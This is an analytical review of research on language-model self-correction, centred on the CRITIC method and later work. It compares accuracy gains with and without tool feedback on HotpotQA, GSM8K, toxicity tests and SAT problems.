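A wrong assessment can also lead to a right answer. In the HotpotQA question about which of two musical acts has more instruments per person, the model first chose the band Wolf Alice. After searching, it counted the members of a backing band for Badly Drawn Boy, a solo musician, and settled on a ratio of 4:1 for him and 1:1 for Wolf Alice. In its final reasoning, it described a "solo act with four people" and a band of four with one instrument between them. The new answer, Badly Drawn Boy, is correct, and Gou and colleagues list the trace as a case of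 repaired reasoning. But with only two candidates, a model that abandons a wrong answer for any reason will usually choose the right one.

### Detecting wrong answers

A critique could be useful even if the model never revised its answer, because it could help a user decide which answers to distrust. Gou and colleagues tested how well ChatGPT could judge whether its own chain-of-thought answers were correct. On HotpotQA, it judged 54.0% of them correctly on its own and 76.5% with CRITIC. Because 59.1% of the answers were wrong, rejecting every answer would have been more accurate than ChatGPT's unaided judgment.

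The improvement was smaller on AmbigNQ and TriviaQA. On AmbigNQ, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.0%. On TriviaQA, it reached 88.2%, less than two points higher than accepting every answer would give.

Accuracy depends on where one draws the line between trusting and distrusting an answer. The researchers therefore also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a confidence score ranks answers without fixing a line. If *s* is the confidence score, AUROC is

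$$P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

for a right answer and a wrong answer drawn at random. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

To get a confidence score from CRITIC, the model ended its critique by choosing one of four verdicts, from "absolutely correct" to "absolutely wrong". The verdicts were scored from 4 down to 1, and the confidence score was their average, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. The comparison method, which needs no search or critique, sampled 20 chains of thought and used the share that agreed with the original answer.

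On HotpotQA, the two methods tied at 0.831. CRITIC scored higher on AmbigNQ (0.810 to 0.760) and TriviaQA (0.818 to 0.745). This may be because a model can go wrong at several points in a multi-hop question, so a model that is guessing gives different answers each time. A model that has learned a single fact wrongly may repeat the mistake in all 20 samples, and only outside evidence will reveal it.

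In this test, repeated sampling was as good as CRITIC at flagging doubtful multi-hop answers, but less effective at replacing them. ChatGPT's majority answers scored 35.8% on HotpotQA, compared with 40.3% for CRITIC.

### HotpotQA now, and models trained to check evidence

HotpotQA is much less challenging than it was in 2023. The best score that Gou and colleagues listed that year was 67.5% exact match, from a system trained on labelled data. Tie and colleagues later averaged the results of several models, mostly from 2024, and found 80.8% accuracy with a plain prompt and 83.3% with a chain of thought. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Tie and colleagues scored more leniently, with people and a language model judging unclear answers. Current models are stronger still, and many of the reference answers are faulty, so HotpotQA probably leaves little room to show a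 gain from correction.

Tie and colleagues tested several correction methods on HotpotQA, but not CRITIC. RARR, which checks against retrieved text, and Self-Refine, which uses no outside information, both reached 85.5%. Reflexion reached 88.0% with tools and 69.5% without them. The tests used only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points are uncertain, but the results show no consistent advantage for search.

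Newer research has moved towards smaller models that learn when to search and which information to rely on. *CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a separate critic to Search-R1, a system that uses reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outcomes) to learn to search. This resembles running CRITIC on ReAct's answers. Search-R1 alone answered 48.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly, as judged by a language model. Adding an untrained critic lowered this to 46.8%, a drop similar to ChatGPT's in 2023.

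They then trained the critic using labels from a stronger model, penalising false alarms more heavily than missed errors. Accuracy rose to 50.6%. On Natural Questions, the dataset behind AmbigNQ, it rose from 51.6% to 57.5%, although the critic had trained only on HotpotQA. The reported rate of harmful edits on HotpotQA fell from 23.1% to 1.8%, while the rate of corrected answers rose from 2.6% to 28.2%. Those rates are hard to reconcile with an overall gain of two points, so they may describe a different sample. Still, the results suggest that a critic has to be trained to avoid false alarms before it can improve answers that already draw on a search. The results don't include a plain retry, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the second attempt alone.

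*HALT* (2026) applies verification earlier, to decide when a model has searched enough. A verifier with 3 billion parameters compares each fact that a question requires with the evidence found so far, and labels it as a full match, a partial match or no match. After training on HotpotQA, the verifier averaged an F1 of 0.93 across the three labels on new questions. (F1 here measures correct labels, not shared words.) Predicting which facts a question requires was much harder. When a model did this from the question alone, its list agreed with HotpotQA's annotations at an F1 of only 0.46. The Tennessee Volunteers trace shows the same weakness, since the model had the right fact but misjudged what the question needed.

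The most detailed evidence on learned checking comes from questions about images. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as how long the bird in a photograph incubates its eggs, where the model has to identify the bird and then look up the number. They first examined an existing search model, MMSearch-R1, and found that nearly 45% of its search results were irrelevant. Even when its query was suitable and the evidence was relevant, it answered wrongly more than 28% of the time.

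Their method, SVRL, trains a 7-billion-parameter model to mark each search result as useful or not before it continues. During training, GPT-5 sees the correct answer and labels the results, and the model earns more reward when its marks agree with those labels. The reward for a whole attempt is

$$r = (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{svrl}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $r_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards the required format, and α sets the balance. The term $r_{\text{svrl}}$ covers the marks, the quality and variety of the search queries, and whether the model searched when it could have answered without searching. Because the terms are multiplied, careful checking earns nothing if the final answer is wrong. GPT-5 plays no part once training is over.

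On 1,800 test questions, a strengthened version of MMSearch-R1 scored 56.4%. Training that only discouraged needless searches raised this to 59.9%, and the full method reached 64.2%. The full method searched on 61.2% of the questions, compared with 80.3% for the strengthened MMSearch-R1.

Sathish and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as an outside filter at test time, which gave 60.6%. They treat this as a large gain from removing bad evidence, but the search rates suggest that they added the filter to the model that had already learned to avoid needless searches, in which case it added less than a point. Training on the labels seems to have helped more than filtering. It is also unclear whether the trained model needs to write its marks down, because they didn't test it with the marks removed.

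Unlike CRITIC, SVRL has the model assess the evidence before it has an answer, so there is nothing to revise. But one SVRL experiment is directly relevant to deciding whether to query a tool again. On 256 questions, the researchers allowed up to 15 parallel text searches and took a majority vote over the resulting answers. The baseline stopped improving after about five searches, while the SVRL model kept improving with more. The researchers call these runs preliminary, but extra searches do seem to help a model more when it can write distinct queries and discard poor results.

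## Arithmetic problems checked by running code

CRITIC also raises scores on arithmetic problems, but most of the gain remains when the model doesn't see what its program returned. Gou and colleagues tested it on three datasets of word problems. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems in school mathematics that usually take several steps, SVAMP has shorter problems, and TabMWP has problems that come with a data table. Since the first answer is already a program that Python runs, the experiments test only whether seeing the result helps the model find mistakes in the program.

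The two OpenAI models solved the following percentages of the problems:

| Condition | ChatGPT, GSM8K | ChatGPT, SVAMP | ChatGPT, TabMWP | text-davinci-003, GSM8K | text-davinci-003, SVAMP | text-davinci-003, TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no program | 27.9 | 64.7 | 46.3 | 16.6 | 68.0 | 46.0 |
| Program of thought | 72.5 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 70.1 | 84.0 | 64.6 |
| CRITIC without interpreter output | 77.0 | 82.0 | 87.0 | 68.3 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
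| CRITIC | 78.2 | 83.3 | 89.0 | 72.2 | 80.7 | 87.6 |
| CRITIC, oracle setting | 83.9 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 91.0 | 95.0 |

With ChatGPT on GSM8K, CRITIC scores 5.7 points higher than program of thought with the interpreter's output and 4.5 points higher without it. On TabMWP, the gains are 14.0 and 12.0 points for ChatGPT, and 23.0 and 20.3 points for text-davinci-003.

The other results are less favourable. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 gains 2.1 points with the interpreter's output and loses 1.8 without it. On SVAMP, the same model loses 3.3 points either way. ChatGPT gains 1.3 points on SVAMP with the output and nothing without it.

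Gou and colleagues didn't test CRITIC on the LLaMA-2 models without the code's output. With it, the three model sizes gained 1.7 to 3.0 points on GSM8K, and their SVAMP scores changed by −0.6 to 2.7 points. On TabMWP the gains grew with model size, from 4.7 points for the smallest model to 9.4 for the middle one and 16.0 for the largest.

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. ChatGPT's gain of 1.2 points on GSM8K from using the interpreter's output is about 16 problems. If the two runs disagreed on a tenth of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points. The SVAMP scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a sample of 300 problems. The loss of 3.3 points would then be ten problems, with a standard error of about 1.8 points under the same assumption about disagreement.

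The paper also gives two different values for some GSM8K scores. CRITIC with text-davinci-003 scores 72.2% in one table and 71.2% in another, and the lower score would cut its gain from 2.1 points to 1.1. ChatGPT's direct answers are listed at both 27.9% and 29.6%. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison of CRITIC with and without the output on ChatGPT.

In the "without interpreter output" condition, Python still has to run each program to produce an answer, and its results presumably still determine when a run stops, because the stopping rule compares them. Gou and colleagues describe the change as removing the lines that show the error message and the result. If they changed nothing else, the solved examples in the prompt still contain remarks about results that are no longer shown, such as that −4 pieces of pizza is unreasonable. A model that imitates these examples might estimate the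 result of its own program, which isn't very hard with numbers this small. That could be one reason why removing the output reduces performance so little.

### How much the rewriting could do alone

The gain that remains without the program's output could come from the critique or just from writing the program again. CRITIC rewrites programs even after approving them, so every problem gets new attempts. Gou and colleagues didn't test plain retries or self-consistency on the mathematics datasets, so their results can't separate the two causes.

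A single new attempt shouldn't raise the average score, since it is about as likely to be wrong as the first. Several attempts can raise it, because a run ends early only after three equal results in a row. Correct answers match each other more often than wrong ones do, so this rule works a little like a majority vote.

As an idealised example, suppose that every attempt has an independent 70% chance of being right and that no two wrong answers are the same. With a first program and up to four revisions, the final answer is wrong only if the fifth program is wrong and the first four never include three right answers in a row. The probability of that is

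$$0.3 \times \left(1 - 0.7^4 - 2 \times 0.7^3 \times 0.3\right) \approx 0.17$$

so accuracy would rise from 70% to 83% with no critique at all. The real effect must be much smaller. A model gets some problems right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time, and it often repeats its mistakes. But the gain to be explained is only 4.5 points, and running plain retries with the same stopping rule would have been a cheap way to check.

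In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT revise its programs for GSM8K without tool feedback, and accuracy rose 0.2 points from 74.8%. CRITIC without interpreter output gained 4.5 points from 72.5%. ChatGPT approved nearly all its programs in Self-Refine, which can end the run, whereas CRITIC rewrites a program even if the model approves it. This indirect comparison suggests that rewriting a program matters more than judging whether it is correct, although the prompts differ in other ways and the two groups may have used different versions of ChatGPT.

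Identifying the wrong answers didn't help Self-Refine much. In this oracle setting, ChatGPT reached 76.2%, fixing about 6% of its wrong answers, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.8%, fixing about 13%. CRITIC's oracle run with ChatGPT fixed about 41%, but it also had the interpreter's output.

Rewriting can also greatly reduce accuracy. Gou and colleagues quote an earlier result for Self-Refine with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, in which accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.3% to 26.7%. In the oracle setting, it rose to 76.2%. Together, these results imply that Codex spoiled roughly 69% of the programs that had been right. Gou and colleagues attribute the drop to unreliable feedback about whether the programs were correct. That may fully explain it, but a loss this large could also mean that Codex often failed to produce a usable program when revising. The drop was not typical, as accuracy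 barely changed for the three other models that Madaan and colleagues tested on GSM8K.

### What running a program reveals

An interpreter stops with an error if a program uses a variable that doesn't exist, but it gives no warning if the program solves the wrong problem. If the result is absurd, such as −4 pieces of pizza, the model has to recognise that itself. It can catch a misread problem this way only when the misreading produces an impossible number.

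Gou and colleagues sorted ChatGPT's 363 wrong first programs on GSM8K by the type of error. Their counts imply the following numbers of repairs:

| Error in the first program | Wrong programs | Fixed by CRITIC | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning with a plausible result | 281 | 75 | 26.7% |
| Unreasonable result | 61 | 35 | 57.4% |
| Syntax error | 17 | 6 | 35.3% |
| Runtime error | 4 | 1 | 25.0% |
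| All | 363 | 117 | 32.2% |

The fix rate is highest for unreasonable results, as one would expect if the output helps. The fix rates for crashes mean little because there were only 21 crashes, and repairing them all would have added only 1.6 points. The two kinds of crash also aren't clearly separated, since one of the paper's examples of a syntax error is an undefined variable, which Python detects only when it runs the program.

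CRITIC fixed a much smaller share of the programs with faulty reasoning than of those with unreasonable results, but faulty reasoning was so common that it accounted for 75 of the 117 repairs. CRITIC also broke 41 programs that had been correct, which nearly offsets the 42 repairs of crashes and unreasonable results. Almost all of the net gain of 76 therefore corresponds to the repairs of faulty reasoning, where the program's output had looked fine. This is consistent with the small effect of hiding the output.

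Even with a clear error message, the model still has to solve the problem. In one trace, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it takes to have 60. Eight melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The first program never finishes, and the interpreter returns a timeout. The model's critique correctly identifies an infinite loop and the need to convert the melting rate to an hourly one. The new program gets the conversion wrong and calculates how many snowballs melt, but doesn't use that number. It divides 60 by 20 and returns 3 hours, which is plausible enough that the interpreter's output no longer shows that anything is wrong.

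The tool feedback works better when the fault is a simple coding error. For a problem about the fruit from an avocado tree, the first program uses the tenth year's harvest to calculate the eighth year's before the tenth has been calculated. The interpreter returns an error naming the missing variable. The model swaps the two lines, and the program produces the correct total of 2,350. The calculations were correct apart from their order, so the error message contained nearly everything the model needed to fix the program.

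### When correction lowers the score

We can check the formula for the net gain, $f(1-a) - ba$, with the GSM8K counts. The initial accuracy *a* is 956/1,319 (about 0.725), the fix rate *f* is 117/363 (about 0.322) and the break rate *b* is 41/956 (about 0.043). The fixes add 8.9 points and the breakages remove 3.1, for a net gain of 5.8 points. The difference between the published scores is 5.7 points rather than 5.8 because of rounding.

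Now suppose that a model already solves 95% of the problems and has the same fix and break rates:

$$0.05 \times 0.322 - 0.95 \times 0.043 \approx -0.025$$

Its accuracy would fall by about 2.5 points. On the same 1,319 problems, it would fix about 21 wrong answers but spoil about 54 right ones. The break rate is only 4.3%, but it now applies to almost the whole dataset.

Setting the net gain to zero gives the accuracy at which correction stops paying:

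$$a^* = \frac{f}{f+b}$$

With CRITIC's rates, this is about 88%. A model at 95% with the same fix rate would improve only if its break rate were below 1.7%.

The fix rate probably wouldn't stay the same, however. A better model makes fewer easy mistakes, so the remaining ones should be harder to fix. It may also be better at leaving right answers alone. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of both effects in *AgentV-RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to criticise solutions from a separate 7-billion-parameter model, which then revises them. The verifier can run Python while checking a solution.

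In the first round of revision on GSM8K, accuracy rose from about 80.6% to 94.6%. The revisions corrected wrong answers on 14.5% of the problems and made right answers wrong on 0.5%. The second round corrected 0.4% and made 0.9% wrong, so accuracy fell to 94.1%. The third round corrected 1.0% and made 1.0% wrong, so accuracy stayed the same.

From the first round to the second, the fix rate fell from about 75% to 7%, while the break rate rose from 0.6% to 1.0%. The second round therefore lowered accuracy, even though it broke right answers far less often than CRITIC had in 2023. When most answers are already right, it makes sense to stop after one round unless an outside signal shows which ones are wrong.

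The estimated break rate of 12% on HotpotQA is probably somewhat high. It came from the gap between the oracle and ordinary runs, and the same calculation on GSM8K would put the loss from broken answers at 5.7 points, when the actual count gives 3.1. The gap also includes wrong answers that an ordinary run fixes and then spoils again, where an oracle run would have stopped after the fix. The overestimate may be smaller on HotpotQA because all the runs there used greedy decoding.

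### Repairs that the critique doesn't explain

Two of Gou and colleagues' own traces cast doubt on whether a critique explains the revision that follows it, although the researchers present interpretability as one of CRITIC's advantages.

One is the dance-class problem, in which the model approves a wrong program and then replaces it with a right one. The new program calculates how many students remain before calculating how many take jazz. The first program left out this step, but the model never mentions it in the critique. A reader who relied on the critique would conclude that the first answer, 55%, was right.

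In the other trace, the critique does find fault with the program. Mark is choosing between two venues for a party. The first charges $200, and Mark expects to pay another $5 per guest for food. The second charges $25 per guest with food included. If *x* is the number of guests, the costs are equal when

$$200 + 5x = 25x$$

so the answer is 10.

The first program crashes while writing out this kind of equation using `x`. The critique gives the cause as an undefined `x`, but Python has a different error for that. The error it returned means the program tried to add a number to text, so `x` must already have held text. The crash was lucky because the next line would have divided 200 by 25 and returned 8, a whole number of guests that would have passed the check for reasonable results.

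The model also correctly writes that the program should set the two costs equal, but its new program doesn't do this properly. It adds the cost of food to the second venue's price and divides 200 by 25 + 5, which gives 6.67 guests.

In the second round, the model's critique includes a copy of the program and a statement that the calculation is wrong, but the only reason given is that the number of guests must be whole. Taken literally, this would only mean rounding 6.67 up to 7. The new program does round up, but it also changes 25 + 5 to 25 − 5, which the critique doesn't mention. That second change fixes the program. Dividing 200 by 20 gives exactly 10, so the rounding has no effect.

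The critique could still have helped. A fractional number of guests is a real symptom of the wrong equation, and it may have led the model to set up the calculation more carefully. Or the random sampling used for revisions may have happened to produce a better program. The written critique doesn't show which of these happened.

A rough test is whether someone given only the critique and the old program would write the new program. Both critiques fail, because that person would leave the dance class program alone and would probably answer 7 for the venues. The traces are hand-picked, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a successful repair is poor evidence that the critique identified the mistake. Comparing the two programs line by line is a better way to find out why an answer changed.

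### Verification and code in newer systems

Newer experiments separate the effect of careful checking from that of running code more directly, though they use trained models rather than CRITIC's prompt. The verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained checks each solution in two passes, one following the solution from the problem to its answer and the other working back from the answer to the problem's conditions. In each pass, the model plans a list of checks, carries them out one at a time and gives a verdict. It can run Python up to three times.

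To test the verifier, they had another model write 128 solutions to each problem, and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. The problems came from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and Gaokao2023, which draws on China's university entrance exam. The percentages of problems with a correct final choice were:

| Verifier | MATH500 | Gaokao2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, checking in a single pass | 72.4 | 51.9 |
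| Structured verifier without Python | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| Structured verifier with Python | 79.0 | 57.4 |

The structured verifier without Python accounts for 5.0 of the 6.6 points gained on MATH500 and 3.1 of the 5.5 gained on Gaokao2023. Similarly, most of ChatGPT's gain with CRITIC didn't need the interpreter's output. But with 32 solutions per problem on Gaokao2023, the structured verifier without Python did no better than the original model, and adding Python raised the score by 2.6 points.

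It is also unclear which part of the structured verifier helps. Besides the list of checks, it has extra training, and the full version writes about 8,300 tokens for each solution, compared with about 2,600 for the original model, and takes nearly three times as long. Unlike in CRITIC's experiment, though, the gain can't come from a fresh attempt at the problem, because all the verifiers choose from the same solutions and none of them revises anything.

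The verifier ran code somewhat more often when its verdict was right (a mean of 1.60 calls) than when it was wrong (1.34). In at least half of the cases where the verdict was wrong, it had run no code. This might mean that running code prevents mistakes, or that problems that are easy to check by calculation are easier to judge anyway.

A tool matters much more when the model needs it to do the calculation in the first place. In *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models to mix written reasoning with web searches and Python. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full system solved 60.5% of the mathematics problems. Removing only the written reasoning lowered this to 52.3%, and removing only the Python interpreter lowered it to 42.8%.

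This experiment and CRITIC's measure different things, although their results look opposite, with the tool contributing more than the writing here. In CRITIC, even the condition without interpreter output gets its answers from running programs, whereas Wu and colleagues removed the ability to run programs altogether. Their training and test data also include about 6,000 problems written to require a calculator, such as finding the sine of 75,203,372.15922138 radians, which few models could get right by writing out the steps. Their system also reasons before it answers, so the experiment doesn't test critiques.

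Running code now helps little on GSM8K. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 95.4% of the problems without tools and 95.1% with search and Python. On the calculator problems, the same tools raised its score from 44.0% to 76.2%. The arithmetic in GSM8K is easy for such a model, so most of its remaining mistakes are presumably misreadings and faulty reasoning, which running the code doesn't expose. A general model of the same size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, dropped from 62.5% to 58.3% on GSM8K with the tools.

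The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than these, so GSM8K is no longer a very useful test of them. GPT-4 already scored above 92% in 2023, too high for CRITIC to produce a gain at its measured rates. Research on correction has largely moved to harder problems, where more first answers are wrong.

CRITIC did badly in a later test on GSM8K. Tie and colleagues found an average accuracy of 86.5% with a plain prompt, 92.0% with a chain of thought and 77.5% with CRITIC. In most of the tests, newer models correcting themselves without tools did better than with the plain prompt. The high starting score doesn't explain CRITIC's nine-point loss, because at 86.5% the rates from 2023 would predict a gain of a little over half a point. The sample had only about 100 problems, but the scores were averaged over several models, so a loss that large is unlikely to be just noise. More likely, Tie and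 colleagues ran the method differently. They give knowledge bases and Google search as examples of the external resources that CRITIC and similar methods use, so their version may not have run any code.

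## Critique without a tool

Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models usually reasoned less accurately after reviewing their own answers. CRITIC without its tool made little difference on factual questions but produced sizeable gains on some arithmetic tests. So a written critique may be enough for some tasks.

Huang and colleagues had a model answer a question, review its answer, and answer again with the review in the prompt, for up to two rounds. They used GSM8K, 100 HotpotQA questions and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They also ran the test in an oracle setting. The percentages of correct answers were:

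| Model and dataset | First answer | After two reviews | Oracle setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Every score rises in the oracle setting and falls without the oracle. Huang and colleagues argue that gains made with an oracle, such as Reflexion's on HotpotQA, don't show that a model can correct itself.

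Besides protecting right answers, the oracle rules out wrong options. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question, so guessing at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer would fix half of the errors within two tries. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% without any critique, compared with the 89.7% it actually reached.

The size of the losses depends partly on the wording of the review prompt. The prompt in the printed GSM8K examples includes "find problems with your answer", a leading request like CRITIC's. Huang and colleagues tried three other wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 70B. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its score fell by half a point on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. That is one question out of 200 on each dataset, which is closer to no gain than to harm. Llama-2 lost at least 20 points on GSM8K with every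 wording.

A review can correct the answer but misdescribe the mistake. In one printed example, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 people, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first removes the four absentees and then multiplies by 0.75, so it subtracts them twice and gets $18. Its review describes the 0.75 bags per invited guest as the error, although the problem states that figure. It then multiplies 16 by 3/4 and gets the correct cost, $24. The new answer in CRITIC's dance-class trace is also better than the explanation for it.

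### Toxicity and the external scorer

In CRITIC's toxicity test, the model's own judgment didn't help, although Huang and colleagues suggest that judging tone may be easier than finding a reasoning error. They note that models can often tell whether a response is inappropriate.

Gou and colleagues took 1,000 harmless openings from a dataset designed to provoke offensive text and had the models write 25 continuations of each. The tool was Perspective API, a free Google service that scores text for overall toxicity and for six specific kinds, such as insults and profanity. The software put the highest of the six scores into a fixed sentence, such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult", and the model wrote a new continuation. A run ended when overall toxicity fell below 10% or after four rounds. Without the tool, the model had to supply the score itself.

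The table gives the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 50% for toxicity:

| Condition | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.192 | 0.210 |
| CRITIC with Perspective | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| CRITIC without Perspective | 0.223 | 0.227 |

The two versions of CRITIC differ more sharply on this task than on any other. The reductions with Perspective are far too large to be chance. The increases without it are less certain, since the standard error of a difference between two such shares is about 0.018 if we treat the runs as independent.

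However, the same Perspective scores guided the revisions, determined when to stop and were used to evaluate the results. A run could continue until the score was low, so a low final score is partly a result of the stopping rule. If Perspective underrates some kind of offensive text, CRITIC can produce that text and still do well in the evaluation.

The model without the tool also had to guess from only a few examples how Perspective would score a text. In one example, a fragment about a man hanging himself is scored 53% for "threat", and the replacement offered as safe is a news item about a strangling. A person would struggle to work out the scoring standard from that.

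The test provides little evidence about written critiques, because the critique is only a score. It also lacks a condition in which the software generates a new continuation whenever the score is too high, without telling the model why. That might have worked nearly as well. For about four in five openings, none of ChatGPT's 25 original continuations exceeded the 50% mark, so a new one would usually have been acceptable.

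### Tasks that a model can check for itself

The best evidence for critique without a tool comes from tasks where the prompt already contains everything needed to check an answer. Stav and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks, and the clearest gains were on logical formulas, a task known as Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The model has to choose values that make a whole formula true, such as

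$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (x_2 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor x_4)$$

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each clause needs at least one true part. Suppose a model proposes that $x_2$ and $x_4$ are true and the other two are false. The first clause fails because all three of its parts are false. Making $x_1$ true repairs it and leaves the second clause satisfied. With *n* variables there are $2^n$ possible assignments of true and false.

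Two of the other benchmarks were BBEH (BIG-Bench Extra Hard), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, from which the researchers took multiple-choice questions at expert level. The percentages correct before and after revision were:

| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
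| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The Gemini Pro row mixes two models. Google withdrew the preview of Gemini 3 Pro during the study, so the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro for Humanity's Last Exam.

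The difference between the tasks is clearest for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the 234 SAT problems, it fixed 42 of its 57 wrong answers and broke none of its 177 right ones. On 200 expert questions, it fixed 22 of 178 wrong answers but broke 17 of the 22 right ones. At those rates, the net-gain formula gives a break-even accuracy of about 14%. Haiku started at 11%, so it gained slightly, but only because it had so few right answers to lose.

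On a SAT problem, the model can check its own answer without a tool. By going through the clauses, it can find out whether the answer is right and, if not, which clause fails, much as a Python error message identifies a faulty line. It has no comparable check for an expert question. Being able to check an answer therefore helps in two ways, by showing the model what to repair and by giving it a reason to leave a right answer alone.

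To test whether this holds more widely, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate how easy each of BBEH's 23 sub-tasks is to check and how much reasoning it requires. They compared the ratings with the average gain from revision using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for amount of reasoning.

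Accuracy rose by 10.1 points on counting objects and 7.9 on sorting words, which the raters considered easy to check. It fell by 4.3 points on recommending films, which they considered hard to check. But the largest gain, 16.2 points, was on zebra puzzles (using clues to work out who lives in which house), which had a checkability rating of only 36 out of 100. A bracket-matching task had the highest rating, 83, and gained only 3.1 points. The correlation supports the explanation, but it is based on only 23 sub-tasks and ratings from language models, and it doesn't show that checkability causes the gains.

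The model also has to use the check. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. The player can't reliably test a clue without the partner's response. When asked to reconsider, Haiku changed its clue about 99% of the time, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Other models changed their clues less often, and their scores rose.

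### What revision adds on checkable tasks

Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with repeated sampling, so their study can't fully separate the effect of the critique from that of a second attempt. On the SAT problems, Haiku fixed 42 wrong answers and broke none of its 177 right ones. A plain retry would have broken some, because Haiku fails about a quarter of the problems on its first attempt. This suggests that the model could tell which answers to keep. The fixes might still owe more to the second attempt than to anything the model wrote about the failed clauses.

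The first SAT prompt contains the rule for satisfying a clause and a request for an assignment that satisfies them all, but only the revision prompt also includes an instruction to check each clause one by one. Stav and colleagues took care not to add new information about the task at the revision stage, but this instruction is still useful guidance on method. Adding it to the first prompt might have produced some of the same gain, as happened when Huang and colleagues moved Self-Refine's fuller instructions into the initial prompt.

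A majority vote would be a poor control here, because a formula can have many satisfying assignments and correct answers may differ. A better control would be to sample several assignments and use a short program to find one that works. The program would also catch every wrong answer, including the 15 that were still wrong after Haiku's revision. So a reliable tool is often easy to write for the tasks that a model can best manage without one.

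Self-critique doesn't always improve accuracy, even when answers are easy to check. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several correction methods on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. A proposed solution takes only a few seconds to check. Yet one round of Self-Refine lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, from 84.7% to 52.0%. The model corrected about a third of its wrong answers but replaced about 45% of its right answers with wrong ones. The same method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 17.4% to 33.7%.

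It's unclear why DeepSeek-R1 did so badly. A general request for feedback may not prompt a model to redo the arithmetic, whereas the SAT prompt requires a clause-by-clause check. Some of the loss might also come from the format of the revised answers. With another method in the same experiment, which has the model write and answer a checklist, o3-mini fell from 86.7% to 0% on this game. A model that had solved most of the puzzles is unlikely to then fail all of them, so a formatting or scoring problem seems more plausible there.

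### Small models and the cost of a second look

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, supplies the comparison that Stav and colleagues left out, but on smaller models and ordinary mathematics. The experiment used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 problems each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Self-Refine had three rounds of criticism and revision. Mirzaei counted every token it generated, including the critiques, and spent the same number on independent chains of thought followed by a majority vote. The percentages correct were:

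| Model and dataset | One chain of thought | Self-Refine | Majority vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

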